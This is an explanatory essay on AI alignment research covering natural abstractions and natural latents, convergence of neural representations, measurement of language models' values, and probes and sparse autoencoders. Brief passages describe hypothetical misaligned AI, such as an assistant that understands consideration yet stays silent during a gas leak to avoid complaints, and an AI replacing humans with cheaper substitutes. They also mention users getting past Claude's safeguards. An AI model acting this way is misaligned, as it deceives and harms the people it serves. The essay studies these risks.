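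John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls a related difficulty the "pointers problem". People mostly value variables in their own models of the world, not things they observe directly. These variables are *latent*, meaning that a person infers them from observations and uses them to explain those observations. The resident cares about her father's recovery, which she infers from phone calls and what the doctors tell her. Forged messages with good news would give her the same observations as a real recovery, but not what she wants. To serve her, the assistant has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to the recovery in hers. Sometimes an assistant's model has nothing that corresponds to what a person values. For example, a man may want his dead grandmother's spirit to be at peace, and an assistant with no spirits in its model would have to decide whether to disregard the wish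 or help him with the ceremonies.

### Natural abstractions and natural latents

These problems would be much less serious if different minds tended to learn the same variables. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that they do. He proposes that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small summary of their details, that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that a wide variety of learning systems will discover roughly the same ones. For example, anyone who wants to predict how a gear will move the rest of a machine needs to know its angle but not the positions of its atoms. Like Williams's absolute conception, the hypothesis is about what very different investigators would agree on, but it is empirical and extends to ordinary things such as trees.

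Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this idea mathematically precise. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that an agent can observe, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable in its model. $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, neither part tells us anything more about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
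- Redundancy: we can recover $\Lambda$ from either part alone, so $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$ are both zero or close to it. Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a thermometer takes 200 readings of a room at constant temperature, each with an independent random error of about one degree. If we don't know the temperature, a first reading of 25 degrees leads us to expect that the others will be high too. Once we know that the room is at 20 degrees, a reading of 21 doesn't help us predict the next one, so the temperature meets the mediation condition. If we divide the readings into two batches of 100, the average of each batch will typically be within about 0.1 degrees of the true temperature. We can therefore recover the temperature fairly precisely from either batch, so the temperature also comes close to meeting the redundancy condition.

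Other variables meet only one of the conditions. We could tell from either batch whether the room is above 15 degrees, but knowing this would not make the batches independent, because a very high average in one would still lead us to expect a high average in the other. The temperature together with a list of all the errors in the first batch makes the batches independent, but we can't recover those errors from the second batch.

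We group the readings into batches because a single reading gives the temperature only to within a degree or so. A looser version of redundancy requires only that we can recover the latent after leaving out any one reading, which is easy with the other 199. Wentworth and Lorell discuss 1,000 rolls of a biased die, where any 999 rolls give about the same estimate of the bias. Their bounds on the error weaken as the number of parts grows, so they recommend treating the rolls as two batches of 500.

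Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who may use different latent variables. It assumes that both reason by the rules of probability, agree on how to divide some observations into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make the same predictions about them. It also assumes that each agent's latents fully explain the connection between the two parts, so the parts are independent given either agent's latents. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latents Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

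The proof is short. Anything we can learn from each part alone is information the two parts share, and Bob's latent must contain all the shared information because the parts are independent once we know it. So Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent. For Alice's guarantee to hold in both cases, her latent must be recoverable from each part, which is the redundancy condition.

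The result survives small errors. If Bob's latent leaves $\epsilon_m$ bits of dependence between the parts, and each part leaves at most $\epsilon_r$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_r$$

Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

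This guarantees that a translation exists, but Bob's latent might contain Alice's in a form that takes enormous effort to extract. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, and the guarantee assumes equal predictions, so it doesn't cover an AI that predicts the relevant observations much better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell also expect that systems with limited capacity will represent natural latents explicitly, because these are the smallest variables that explain how the parts are connected, but they argue for this informally and don't prove it.

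### Whether trained networks converge

Researchers have also looked for shared concepts by comparing trained networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, the shadows are the pictures and sentences that the networks are trained on.

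A network converts each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats as similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed closest to it and the ten other captions that a language model placed closest to its caption, then counted how many of those pictures and captions belonged together. A pair of models would score 1 if all the neighbours matched, and about 0.01 by chance. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the scores reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

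They expect convergence because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, because larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and because training favours simple solutions. They also prove that certain networks would converge in an idealised world. These networks learn to tell whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together in time. The best possible network of this kind makes the similarity of $a$ and $b$ equal, apart from a constant, to

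$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is $\log 8$, whether the network learned from pictures or from sentences. But the proof requires each picture or sentence to capture everything about the event it records. The paper gives a counterexample, "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph, as are many statements about values.

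Convergence doesn't make a concept agent-general. In one of their tests, language models trained only on text arranged colours roughly as people perceive them, and so did a method based on which colours occur together in images. Yet colour was Williams's standard example of a local concept. Both kinds of data reflect human colour vision, because people wrote the text and engineers designed colour cameras to suit human eyes.

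Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in the usual measurements of similarity between networks. Some measures give higher scores to networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so deeper networks are more likely to score well by chance. To correct for both flaws, the team repeatedly shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, redid the whole calculation each time, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced.

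Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For linear CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

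*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once, since the nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances. For each model, the paper connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links that each pair of models shares. All 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models tended to share more, so the agreement is not only local. It weakened when linked items also had to be similar distances apart in both models. Tightening this requirement reduced agreement first to between 35% and 39% of its original level and then to below 6%. Some decline was inevitable, because under the stricter of these two settings a 1% difference in distance reduces a link's weight to about 37%. But the tendency of larger models to agree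 more also weakened, which the strictness alone doesn't explain.

A more serious doubt is that 1,024 items are too few. In so small a collection, two models may agree that a photograph of a car is closest to some other vehicle only because there is nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Back into Plato's Cave* that, with more items, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for a typical pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so a larger collection does not by itself eliminate agreement.

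Agreement on the nearest 1% of items stayed stable as the collection grew. The earlier studies used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so they were probably measuring this coarse agreement. A later study by You and colleagues also used 1,024 items, so it doesn't remove the doubt. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories, such as dogs and cars, but arrange the members of each category differently. More detailed captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

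Language models agreed with one another much more closely. Within a category, the distances assigned by different families of language models correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. This gives some reason to hope that findings about one language model will apply to another. But these models learn from similar human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a system without that writing would learn.

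Even if two networks' representations agreed perfectly, we might not know what they represent. For example, both networks might group together the nights when the resident is asleep and the room is dark, but one might be tracking sleep and the other darkness. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measures Huh and colleagues used cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity, which philosophers call the disjunction problem, and suggests studying the tasks for which a system uses a representation. We could test this by turning on a light while the resident sleeps and seeing whether the assistant still holds her messages.

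*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations share structure across different kinds of data, but rejects the further claim about reality, on the grounds that the probability distribution of events in the world is not a representation and so representations can't converge on it. Huh and colleagues could reply that networks converge on a representation *of* that distribution, and their similarity formula describes such a representation. They offer less evidence about humans. Apart from the test that compared learned colour arrangements with human colour perception, their own experiments mainly compare networks with each other. They also cite studies in which networks partly match brain activity and people's judgements of visual similarity.

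### Whether values are among the shared concepts

Wentworth has said he is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are. Many systems might learn the concepts of sleep, fathers and hospitals, but they wouldn't necessarily all learn how much a father's illness matters compared with a night's sleep.

One reason to expect humans and machines to arrive at the same concepts is that language models learn from people's descriptions of what matters to them. Information about what flatmates regard as considerate, for example, helps predict the next sentence in their quarrel. If we divided a country's conversations about manners into two large batches, we could probably estimate from either batch what people there call considerate, and that pattern would explain much of the resemblance between the batches. So a community's *use* of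 the word "considerate" may be close to a natural latent, even if considerate acts have no neutral feature in common.

Human behaviour has regularities too. For example, someone who turns down her music at midnight is probably also more likely to replace the milk. One commenter on Wentworth's forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued that treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them, so a system that predicts people well should represent their values fairly explicitly. Another objected that what people pursue often differs from what they claim to value. Lucius Bushnaq replied that these claims also help predict behaviour, because people use them to understand themselves. He compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a mathematics problem, which is easier if you know the correct answer.

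However, concepts depend on what a creature needs and can do. Koepke and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each organism has its own perceptual world, made up of heat gradients for a tick and echoes for a bat. They also cite the psychologist James Gibson, who thought that what an organism can do shapes what it perceives. A cleaning robot might put a sleeping cat and a suitcase in the same category, as things to steer around. This category would suit the robot's purposes but would be bad for describing what the cat's owner values.

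Many moralities are also compatible with the same facts. In Putnam's example of the woman alone with her employer, two communities can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether she was unchaste, so a system can't choose between their moralities by predicting the physical world better. To predict both communities well, it needs to represent both moralities, but knowing them gives it no reason to adopt either. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't cover this choice because it concerns predictions, not utilities. Alice and Bob could share the concept of temperature while Alice wants the room at 20 degrees and Bob wants it at 40.

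These arguments make it likely that a capable model trained on human writing can represent human values, including those of communities that disagree with each other, but the model may not act on them. A successful fraudster, for example, understands trust very well and uses that understanding to deceive people. Similarly, an assistant that stays silent during a gas leak because sleeping people don't complain might have an excellent concept of consideration but use it only to predict complaints. On ordinary nights, it would behave just like an assistant that cared about the resident. Even if a model has the right concept, getting it to report honestly what it knows is a separate and difficult problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

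### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky differ

In a 2024 post, Wentworth looks for a small difference in belief that would explain most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. As evidence, he quotes Yudkowsky's earlier claim that AI does not think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

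Wentworth then works out what he would believe if the hypothesis failed. In the extreme case, nobody could translate human concepts faithfully into a powerful AI's ontology. The AI could not share people's values, and it could not reliably follow their instructions because it would have no accurate version of what the instructions mean. Even an AI that wanted to keep humans around would preserve whatever fitted its own category of "humans", and might replace people with something in that category that used fewer resources. Attempts to read its internal activity would find only loose correlations. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in that world.

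He calls this version oversimplified. He expects that a translation exists but is very long in the AI's internal terms, so designers would need great precision to instil it. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have fairly short translations, and the technical approaches to alignment become possible again, though not certain to work.

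Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is less sweeping than the statement Wentworth quoted. He expects an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with human ones where they serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find an AI thinking about electrons. He expects less overlap for concepts related to action, and least for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", which depends on effort. An AI may have nothing like effort, and might instead classify problems by which of several methods work on them. He considers both human values and corrigibility (the disposition to accept correction from people) heavily reflective.

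Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, answers that he could learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy to understand without relying on his own sense of ease. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI *couldn't* represent reflective human concepts. The assistant never gets tired, but it can use the resident's behaviour and messages to learn when she does. Yudkowsky's point still matters, because the assistant has to learn such a concept as a fact about people. It may have no use for the concept when it evaluates its own plans, and might consider a plan simple even though no human could follow it.

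Yudkowsky also suspects that Wentworth is wrong about where they mostly disagree. Even if a fairly short translation exists, he doubts that current machine learning could reliably direct an AI towards any goal its designers intend. Wentworth says he doesn't expect this style of training to do that either. One example of what he hopes for instead is "retargeting the search", which would mean finding the part of a system that searches for plans and directing it at a concept the system already has. That would depend on natural abstraction providing a suitable concept and on researchers being able to find it inside the system.

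## Do lists of human values miss what language models value?

A capable model trained on human writing can probably represent human values, but an overseer also needs to know which values the model acts on. Psychologists have lists of the values people hold and tests to measure them, and many researchers have given those tests to language models. Others suspect the lists leave out much of what a chatbot favours, and have built new lists from text that models wrote.

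### Ten human values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published one of the most widely used lists in 1992. It has ten values in four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation (an exciting life with new experiences) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (ambition and success), power (money and authority over others) |
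| Conservation | Security (personal safety and a stable society), conformity (obeying rules and not upsetting people), tradition (family, cultural or religious practices) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (caring for people close to oneself), universalism (justice, tolerance and care for nature) |

The tenth value, hedonism (enjoying life's pleasures), falls between the first two groups. Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to be compatible and opposite values tend to conflict. Someone who cares a great deal about new experiences, for example, will usually care less about tradition.

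Schwartz started from ideas about human nature and the demands of social life, so his list of values is about people by design. Some of its concepts could apply more widely. Power, for example, is close to an agent-general concept because any agent can have more or less control over resources. But hedonism presupposes pleasure, and tradition presupposes a culture.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describes the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a common way to measure the ten values. The questionnaire contains 40 short descriptions of fictional people, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person resembles them. Researchers can give the same items to a language model, though it is unclear what it means for a chatbot to resemble someone who enjoys life's pleasures.

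### Models compared with people

*Do LLMs Have Values?* avoids that question by asking about opinions. Its researchers gave 106 language models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, economics and social life. They compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people who took the survey between 2017 and 2022. Each model answered every question under 625 invented backgrounds, which varied in economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy. The researchers had marked whether each question counted toward, against or neither way on each of Schwartz's ten values, so they could convert a set of answers into a score for each value.

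They measured the distance between a model $m$ and a human group $h$ with a formula that has two parts:

$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_m - \mu_h \rVert^2 + D$$

Here $\mu_m$ and $\mu_h$ are the average scores on the ten values, and $D$ measures how differently the answers spread around those averages. The difference between the averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

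Nine of the 12 closed models in the main results, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, came closest to a group that makes up only 10.5% of the human respondents. Only one of the ten open models came closest to this group, whose members score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Models were generally far from people, but there were exceptions. The small model Hunyuan-7B, for example, was 0.41 from the human average, less than the typical distance of 0.53 between people.

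The researchers also report that models are more uniform than human societies, and that the answers of 11 of 21 models varied less than those of the people of any country. But this compares the answers of many different people with those of a single model given different backgrounds. One person's answers, if they took the survey 625 times, would probably also vary less than a country's.

The models' scores for "stimulation" come from their answers to questions about politics and religion, and the researchers decided which answers counted towards it. A high score may therefore reflect a set of opinions rather than a taste for excitement.

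This method can show that a model has an unusual mixture of the ten values, but it can't detect a value outside those ten. The researchers acknowledge that tests designed for people may miss "non-human values features", and they recommend new methods that examine a model's internal representations directly.

### The values in story morals

One study seems to show that Schwartz's list fits models better than people. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels from different countries into 14 languages each. People fluent in those languages wrote 588 morals for the stories, and two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote another 392. The same two models then labelled every moral with any of Schwartz's ten values it expressed. GPT-4o found none of the ten in 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the models' morals. Gemini found none in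 4.8% and 0.1%, respectively.

This doesn't mean that a third of human morals express values missing from the list. One person wrote "Fate always finds you", which describes how life goes without clearly favouring anything. GPT-4o's moral for the same story was that selfless love and sacrifice matter more than survival, which is easy to label. Wu and Piper suggest that models state common values more explicitly than people do. The models' morals over-represented security and benevolence, and under-represented power, achievement and hedonism.

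The size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-4o labeled human morals as expressing none of the values more than seven times as often as Gemini did, and no person checked the labels against a human standard. Wu and Piper also replaced about 12% of the human morals for looking too much like AI text, which may have made the remaining ones less similar to the models' morals. Asking for a story's moral also encourages a human lesson, so even a model with very unusual values might answer in familiar terms.

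### ValueLex

A different approach is to let models supply the list. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, made the first attempt with a method they call ValueLex. It relies on the *lexical hypothesis* from personality research, which holds that if something matters to a group of people, their language will probably come to have a single word for it. The method has four steps:

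1. The researchers asked more than 30 models 15 similar questions about their values. They ran each model with several settings, such as more or less randomness, and counted each combination as a separate respondent. This gave 525 respondents.
2. They used simple rules and GPT-4 to extract value words from the answers. They collected 43,884 words, of which 197 were different.
3. They applied factor analysis, which looks for words that tend to occur together. If answers that mention "kindness" often mention "empathy" but seldom "efficiency", the first two words probably belong to the same factor.
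4. They grouped the words again by similarity of meaning, and GPT-4 chose a name for each group.

The result has three dimensions, each with two parts. *Competence* covers the model's own abilities (words such as "accuracy" and "knowledge") and its usefulness to the user ("helpful", "informative"). *Character* covers sociability ("friendliness") and ideals ("altruism", "freedom"). *Integrity* covers professional conduct ("confidentiality") and ethics ("justice").

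To measure how strongly each model held these values, Biedma and colleagues adapted a psychological test in which people complete unfinished sentences. The models completed 50 openings such as "My greatest worry is", and GPT-4 scored their answers. Its scores agreed fairly closely with those of human scorers. Models tended to score high on Competence, and larger models scored higher.

The questions may have influenced the list. Eight of the 15 address the respondent as an LLM or a language model, which encourages it to describe the role of a language model. The 525 respondents are also far from independent, since they are a few dozen models under different settings.

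One model trained only to predict text, and not yet to act as an assistant, listed family, happiness, work, money, health, faith, religion and friends. Together, models of this kind supplied 564 different words, which the analysis sorted into four groups resembling Schwartz's. Biedma and colleagues conclude that, without further training, models reproduce more of the human values in their training text. So a system that later describes itself in terms of accuracy and confidentiality probably learned to do so from its training as an assistant.

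### Five factors from models' answers

The values a chatbot lists when asked may be a poor guide to what it favours. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, therefore inferred values mainly from models' answers to other questions. They collected text written by models and used a language model to extract short statements that seemed to express values. A second model named the values behind each statement. After removing near-duplicates, they had 123 values.

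They then combined 33 models with 21 instructions to get 693 test subjects. Each subject answered 123 requests for advice, which they designed to involve a dilemma, such as whether to help others at great cost to oneself. Another model scored the answers on all 123 values. Finally, the team looked for a few underlying factors that accounted for much of the variation in the scores. They settled on five:

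- Social Responsibility, which includes equity, empathy and teamwork
- Risk-Taking, which includes boldness and adventure, with stability counting against it
- Rule-Following, which includes order, prudence and reliability
- Self-Competence, which includes confidence and achievement
- Rationality, which includes objectivity and logic

Of the 21 instructions, one was the neutral "You are a helpful assistant", and the other 20 told the model to want something, such as an exciting life or obedience to all rules and laws. Most of these 20 came from Schwartz's values or subdivisions of them, so the opposition between Risk-Taking and Rule-Following may partly reflect how well models act out human values on request.

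Ye and colleagues tested their five factors against Schwartz's system by assuming that each subject's score on a value is a weighted sum of its scores on the factors:

$$x_v = \sum_k \lambda_{vk} f_k + \epsilon_v$$

Here $x_v$ is the score on value $v$, $f_k$ is the score on factor $k$, $\lambda_{vk}$ is the weight that connects them, and $\epsilon_v$ is the part of the score that the factors don't explain. On the comparative fit index, a common measure of fit, 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.9. The five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four groups 0.56, and his ten values 0.23. On another measure, where lower is better, the five factors did slightly worse, with 0.12 against 0.10 and 0.11 for Schwartz's two systems. None of the three systems fits well by the usual standards. The comparison also favoured the five factors, because the team derived them from half of the data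 on the same 123 values but had to match Schwartz's values to those 123 by similarity of meaning.

A simpler test measured how often each list applied to conversations between people and chatbots. The sample was 512 conversations of types likely to involve values. Every one involved at least six of the 123 values, and Schwartz's ten values covered 93% of the conversations. This is quite good coverage for a list less than a tenth as long, although a broad value such as security can apply to a conversation without describing it in much detail.

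### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic looked for values in 700,000 conversations between users and the company's chatbot, Claude. The conversations came from one week in February 2025 and were mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has since been superseded. The researchers kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude itself read the conversations and labelled the values in them. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence an answer. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit her and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

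This produced 3,307 different values for the AI. The researchers sorted them into 266 small clusters, then 26 larger ones, then five top-level groups: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values accounted for more than half of all occurrences. The most common values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These also varied least from task to task. Three-quarters of the values each accounted for less than 0.04% of occurrences.

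Huang and colleagues found few values such as "logical coherence" or "strategic thinking" in the human lists they examined. They think Claude expresses these values because of its work as an assistant, since people often use it for intellectual tasks. But every value on Schwartz's list seemed to have an equivalent among Claude's 3,307 values. Stimulation, for example, corresponded to intellectual curiosity and playfulness.

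Rare labels in the long list, such as "dominance" and "amorality", led the researchers to conversations in which users may have bypassed Claude's safeguards. The researchers passed these conversations on to Anthropic's safety teams. A profile of ten averages would probably have hidden them.

The researchers acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own answers. Human reviewers judged that 98.8% of the labels they checked fitted the conversation, but several different labels can reasonably fit the same conversation. The comparison with users is also uneven, because the labels include implied values for Claude but only stated values for users. This may help explain why users seemed to express values less often.

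### Are these value systems non-human?

Biedma and colleagues use ordinary human words for all the values in the system they found, though they call it "structured, albeit non-human". Accuracy, confidentiality, fairness and helpfulness could come from a code of conduct for accountants or librarians. Schwartz's list omits most of these values because it is about what people want from life. Few people would name thoroughness as a life goal, though an accountant may care about it a great deal at work.

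The lexical hypothesis is also less plausible for models than for people. People coin words over generations for the distinctions they need. A language model gets its vocabulary from people, so it would probably have no word for a machine-specific concept, and ValueLex could not have found such a concept by asking for words. The other two studies have a similar limit, since both used language models to describe values in English.

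In Schwartz's theory, the ten values form a system partly because some of them conflict. A person's pursuit of achievement can conflict with benevolence, for example when a promotion means seeing less of a sick parent. The best reply from Biedma and colleagues is that a model has no personal ambitions of this kind, so its Competence doesn't conflict with its Character. If they are right, the word "helpful" may be misleading when applied to a model, because people often judge helpfulness partly by what the helper gives up.

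Some independent evidence suggests that language models differ from one another in different ways than people do. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires designed for people to 50 language models. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models in the main scores. The paper suggests that the dimensions which distinguish people may not transfer well to language models.

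The evidence that models' values don't conflict is weak. A model that can list as many values as it likes never has to choose between them, so such lists are a poor way to find conflicts. Ye and colleagues used dilemmas instead and found opposition between values, with Risk-Taking negatively correlated with Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality. In real conversations, Claude strongly resisted the user's values about 3% of the time, typically by prioritising harm prevention over doing what the user asked.

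These studies therefore support rearranging human concepts more than adding new ones. None of them applied the same methods to people doing similar work, which would be a direct test. If researchers labelled the values in thousands of answers by librarians and technical support staff, and helpfulness, clarity and thoroughness were the most common, the job would explain the pattern.

### Whether the measurements last

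A value in the sense used here has to hold across many situations, so a single score from any of these lists is weak evidence of one. Biedma and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' scores on human personality tests changed with the wording of the questions. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether scores are stable across repeated tests and different prompts before comparing models. The paper checks this with seven questionnaires, which nine models answered five times each in both Chinese and English.

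Results can also depend on the method. Biedma and colleagues used sentence completion and found hedonism largely irrelevant to language models. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, hedonism was among the three highest values for seven of the 12 closed models. The two studies tested mostly different models, but an overseer who read only one would get a very different impression of whether hedonism matters depending on which one it was.

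In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, the invented backgrounds had large effects on scores for power, stimulation and hedonism, but little effect on those for universalism and benevolence. Direct instructions had larger effects. The researchers tried to shift each of the ten values in two small models, and counted a shift as successful if it was comparable to typical differences between countries. On new data, a prompt alone was enough in 17 of the 20 cases. Perhaps the lasting disposition in these models is to follow instructions, and the ten scores mostly reflect the latest instruction.

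Ye and colleagues report better stability. They measured their five factors once with ordinary questions about values and once with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and each model's two profiles correlated at 0.87 on average. This is encouraging, although they tested only in English. A high correlation may also be easy to get if most chatbots score high on Social Responsibility and low on Risk-Taking whatever the question.

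Stability across languages can be a fault. Wu and Piper asked each model to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country, yet most models' morals varied less across the 14 languages than people's did. An overseer might welcome a model that keeps the same values in Polish and Korean, but a model meant to represent Polish and Korean readers should vary roughly as much as they do.

Few of these studies test whether the measured values predict behaviour. *Teaching Values to Machines* compares models' values with their answers to further questionnaires about helping others and everyday actions. Consistent answers would show that a model can keep up a coherent character, but not that it would act the same way during a task. Ye and colleagues used their factors to predict which of two models was safer, and were right 87% of the time, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four groups and 74% for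 his ten values. The margins of error overlap, and the researchers measured the values from answers to prompts in the same safety test that supplied the safety scores. The result shows that the factors summarise safety-related behaviour well, but it is weak evidence that they predict behaviour in new situations.

When a measured value doesn't persist across situations, the list may not contain the right concept. Suppose the night-time assistant scores high on benevolence when it handles messages from relatives and low with messages from the resident's employer. If it is just avoiding complaints, "benevolence" is the wrong concept, and a better one would give steady scores in both situations. But the assistant may also have no general disposition to describe in any vocabulary. The utilities that researchers fitted to models' choices don't depend on a list of human values, and they also shifted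 when the task changed.

A third possibility is that the disposition is stable but depends on the situation. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often when users asked about relationships, and "human agency" when they asked about the ethics of technology. "Claude values healthy boundaries" would predict little about how it helps with a spreadsheet, but a statement limited to relationship advice might be quite reliable. An overseer would then need many such statements, whatever vocabulary she used. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could score the same answers with several lists and see which list's scores best predict what the model does in a task that none of the lists drew on.

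## Can values be read from inside a model, and in whose terms?

Questionnaires and labelled conversations measure a model's values from what it writes. Researchers with access to the model's internals can instead study the activity that produces the writing. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed so far. We can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to distinctions the model makes, such as whether a text is in French. There might also be a direction for whether the resident is asleep, or even for consideration.

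### Starting from a human word

A *probe* is a direction that someone finds by starting from a label. To look for consideration in the night-time assistant, an engineer could take these steps:

1. Collect some replies that she judges considerate and others that she judges inconsiderate.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activity $h$ at one layer.
3. Average the activity in each group and subtract one average from the other:

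$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{considerate}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{inconsiderate})$$

She then scales $v$ to a length of 1 and scores any new reply by how far its activity extends along $v$. In two dimensions, for example, if $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the reply's activity is $h = (3, 1)$, the score is $0.8 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1 = 3$.

The human concept enters at the first step, when the researcher decides which replies count as considerate. Any other difference between the two groups also affects the direction the probe finds. If her considerate examples are longer, the probe may partly measure length. It also can't reveal a distinction she never thought of, because it is trained only to separate the groups she labeled.

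In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated this procedure for character traits with a method called *persona vectors*. A developer supplies only a description of the trait in ordinary language (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The vector is the difference between the model's average activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The developer can use it to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress a trait that later training introduced by accident. Other researchers used the same procedure to extract ten vectors, one for each end of each of the five dimensions in a standard model of human personality, and combined them to control several traits at once. This shows that a language model represents extraversion, for example, but not that extraversion is one of the main ways models differ from each other.

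### Starting from the activity

A *sparse autoencoder*, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues applied to pairs of responses, finds features first, and people label them later. It learns to rebuild the model's activity $x$ from a large stock of directions $d_i$, using only a few at a time:

$$x \approx \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature, and $z_i$ measures how active it is. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activity while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero. The hospital's message might activate separate features for hospitals, night-time and urgent requests.

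The features come without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They can then give the label to a second model and score it by how well that model predicts where the feature will be active in new texts. The score depends on which new texts they choose. Suppose a feature responds strongly to news of illness and weakly to letters about tax. The label "news of illness" would score well on the strongest examples and worse on a sample that includes the weak ones.

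Human concepts enter this method mainly through the labels, because the model that writes them learned its vocabulary from people. They also enter through the texts researchers train the autoencoder on and the features they choose to examine.

Several teams have applied sparse autoencoders to reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model so that a developer can trace each score to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features by running a reward model on the preferred and rejected responses in a safety dataset. It then tests these features by using them both to corrupt and to clean the preference data.

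Readable labels don't always explain a preference. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the features of a language model that best separate preferred from rejected answers. In a test of truthfulness, four of the top ten features had labels, taken from a public website, that were directly about judging whether a statement is correct. Another was labelled "Concluding or summarizing statements", which has no obvious connection with truth.

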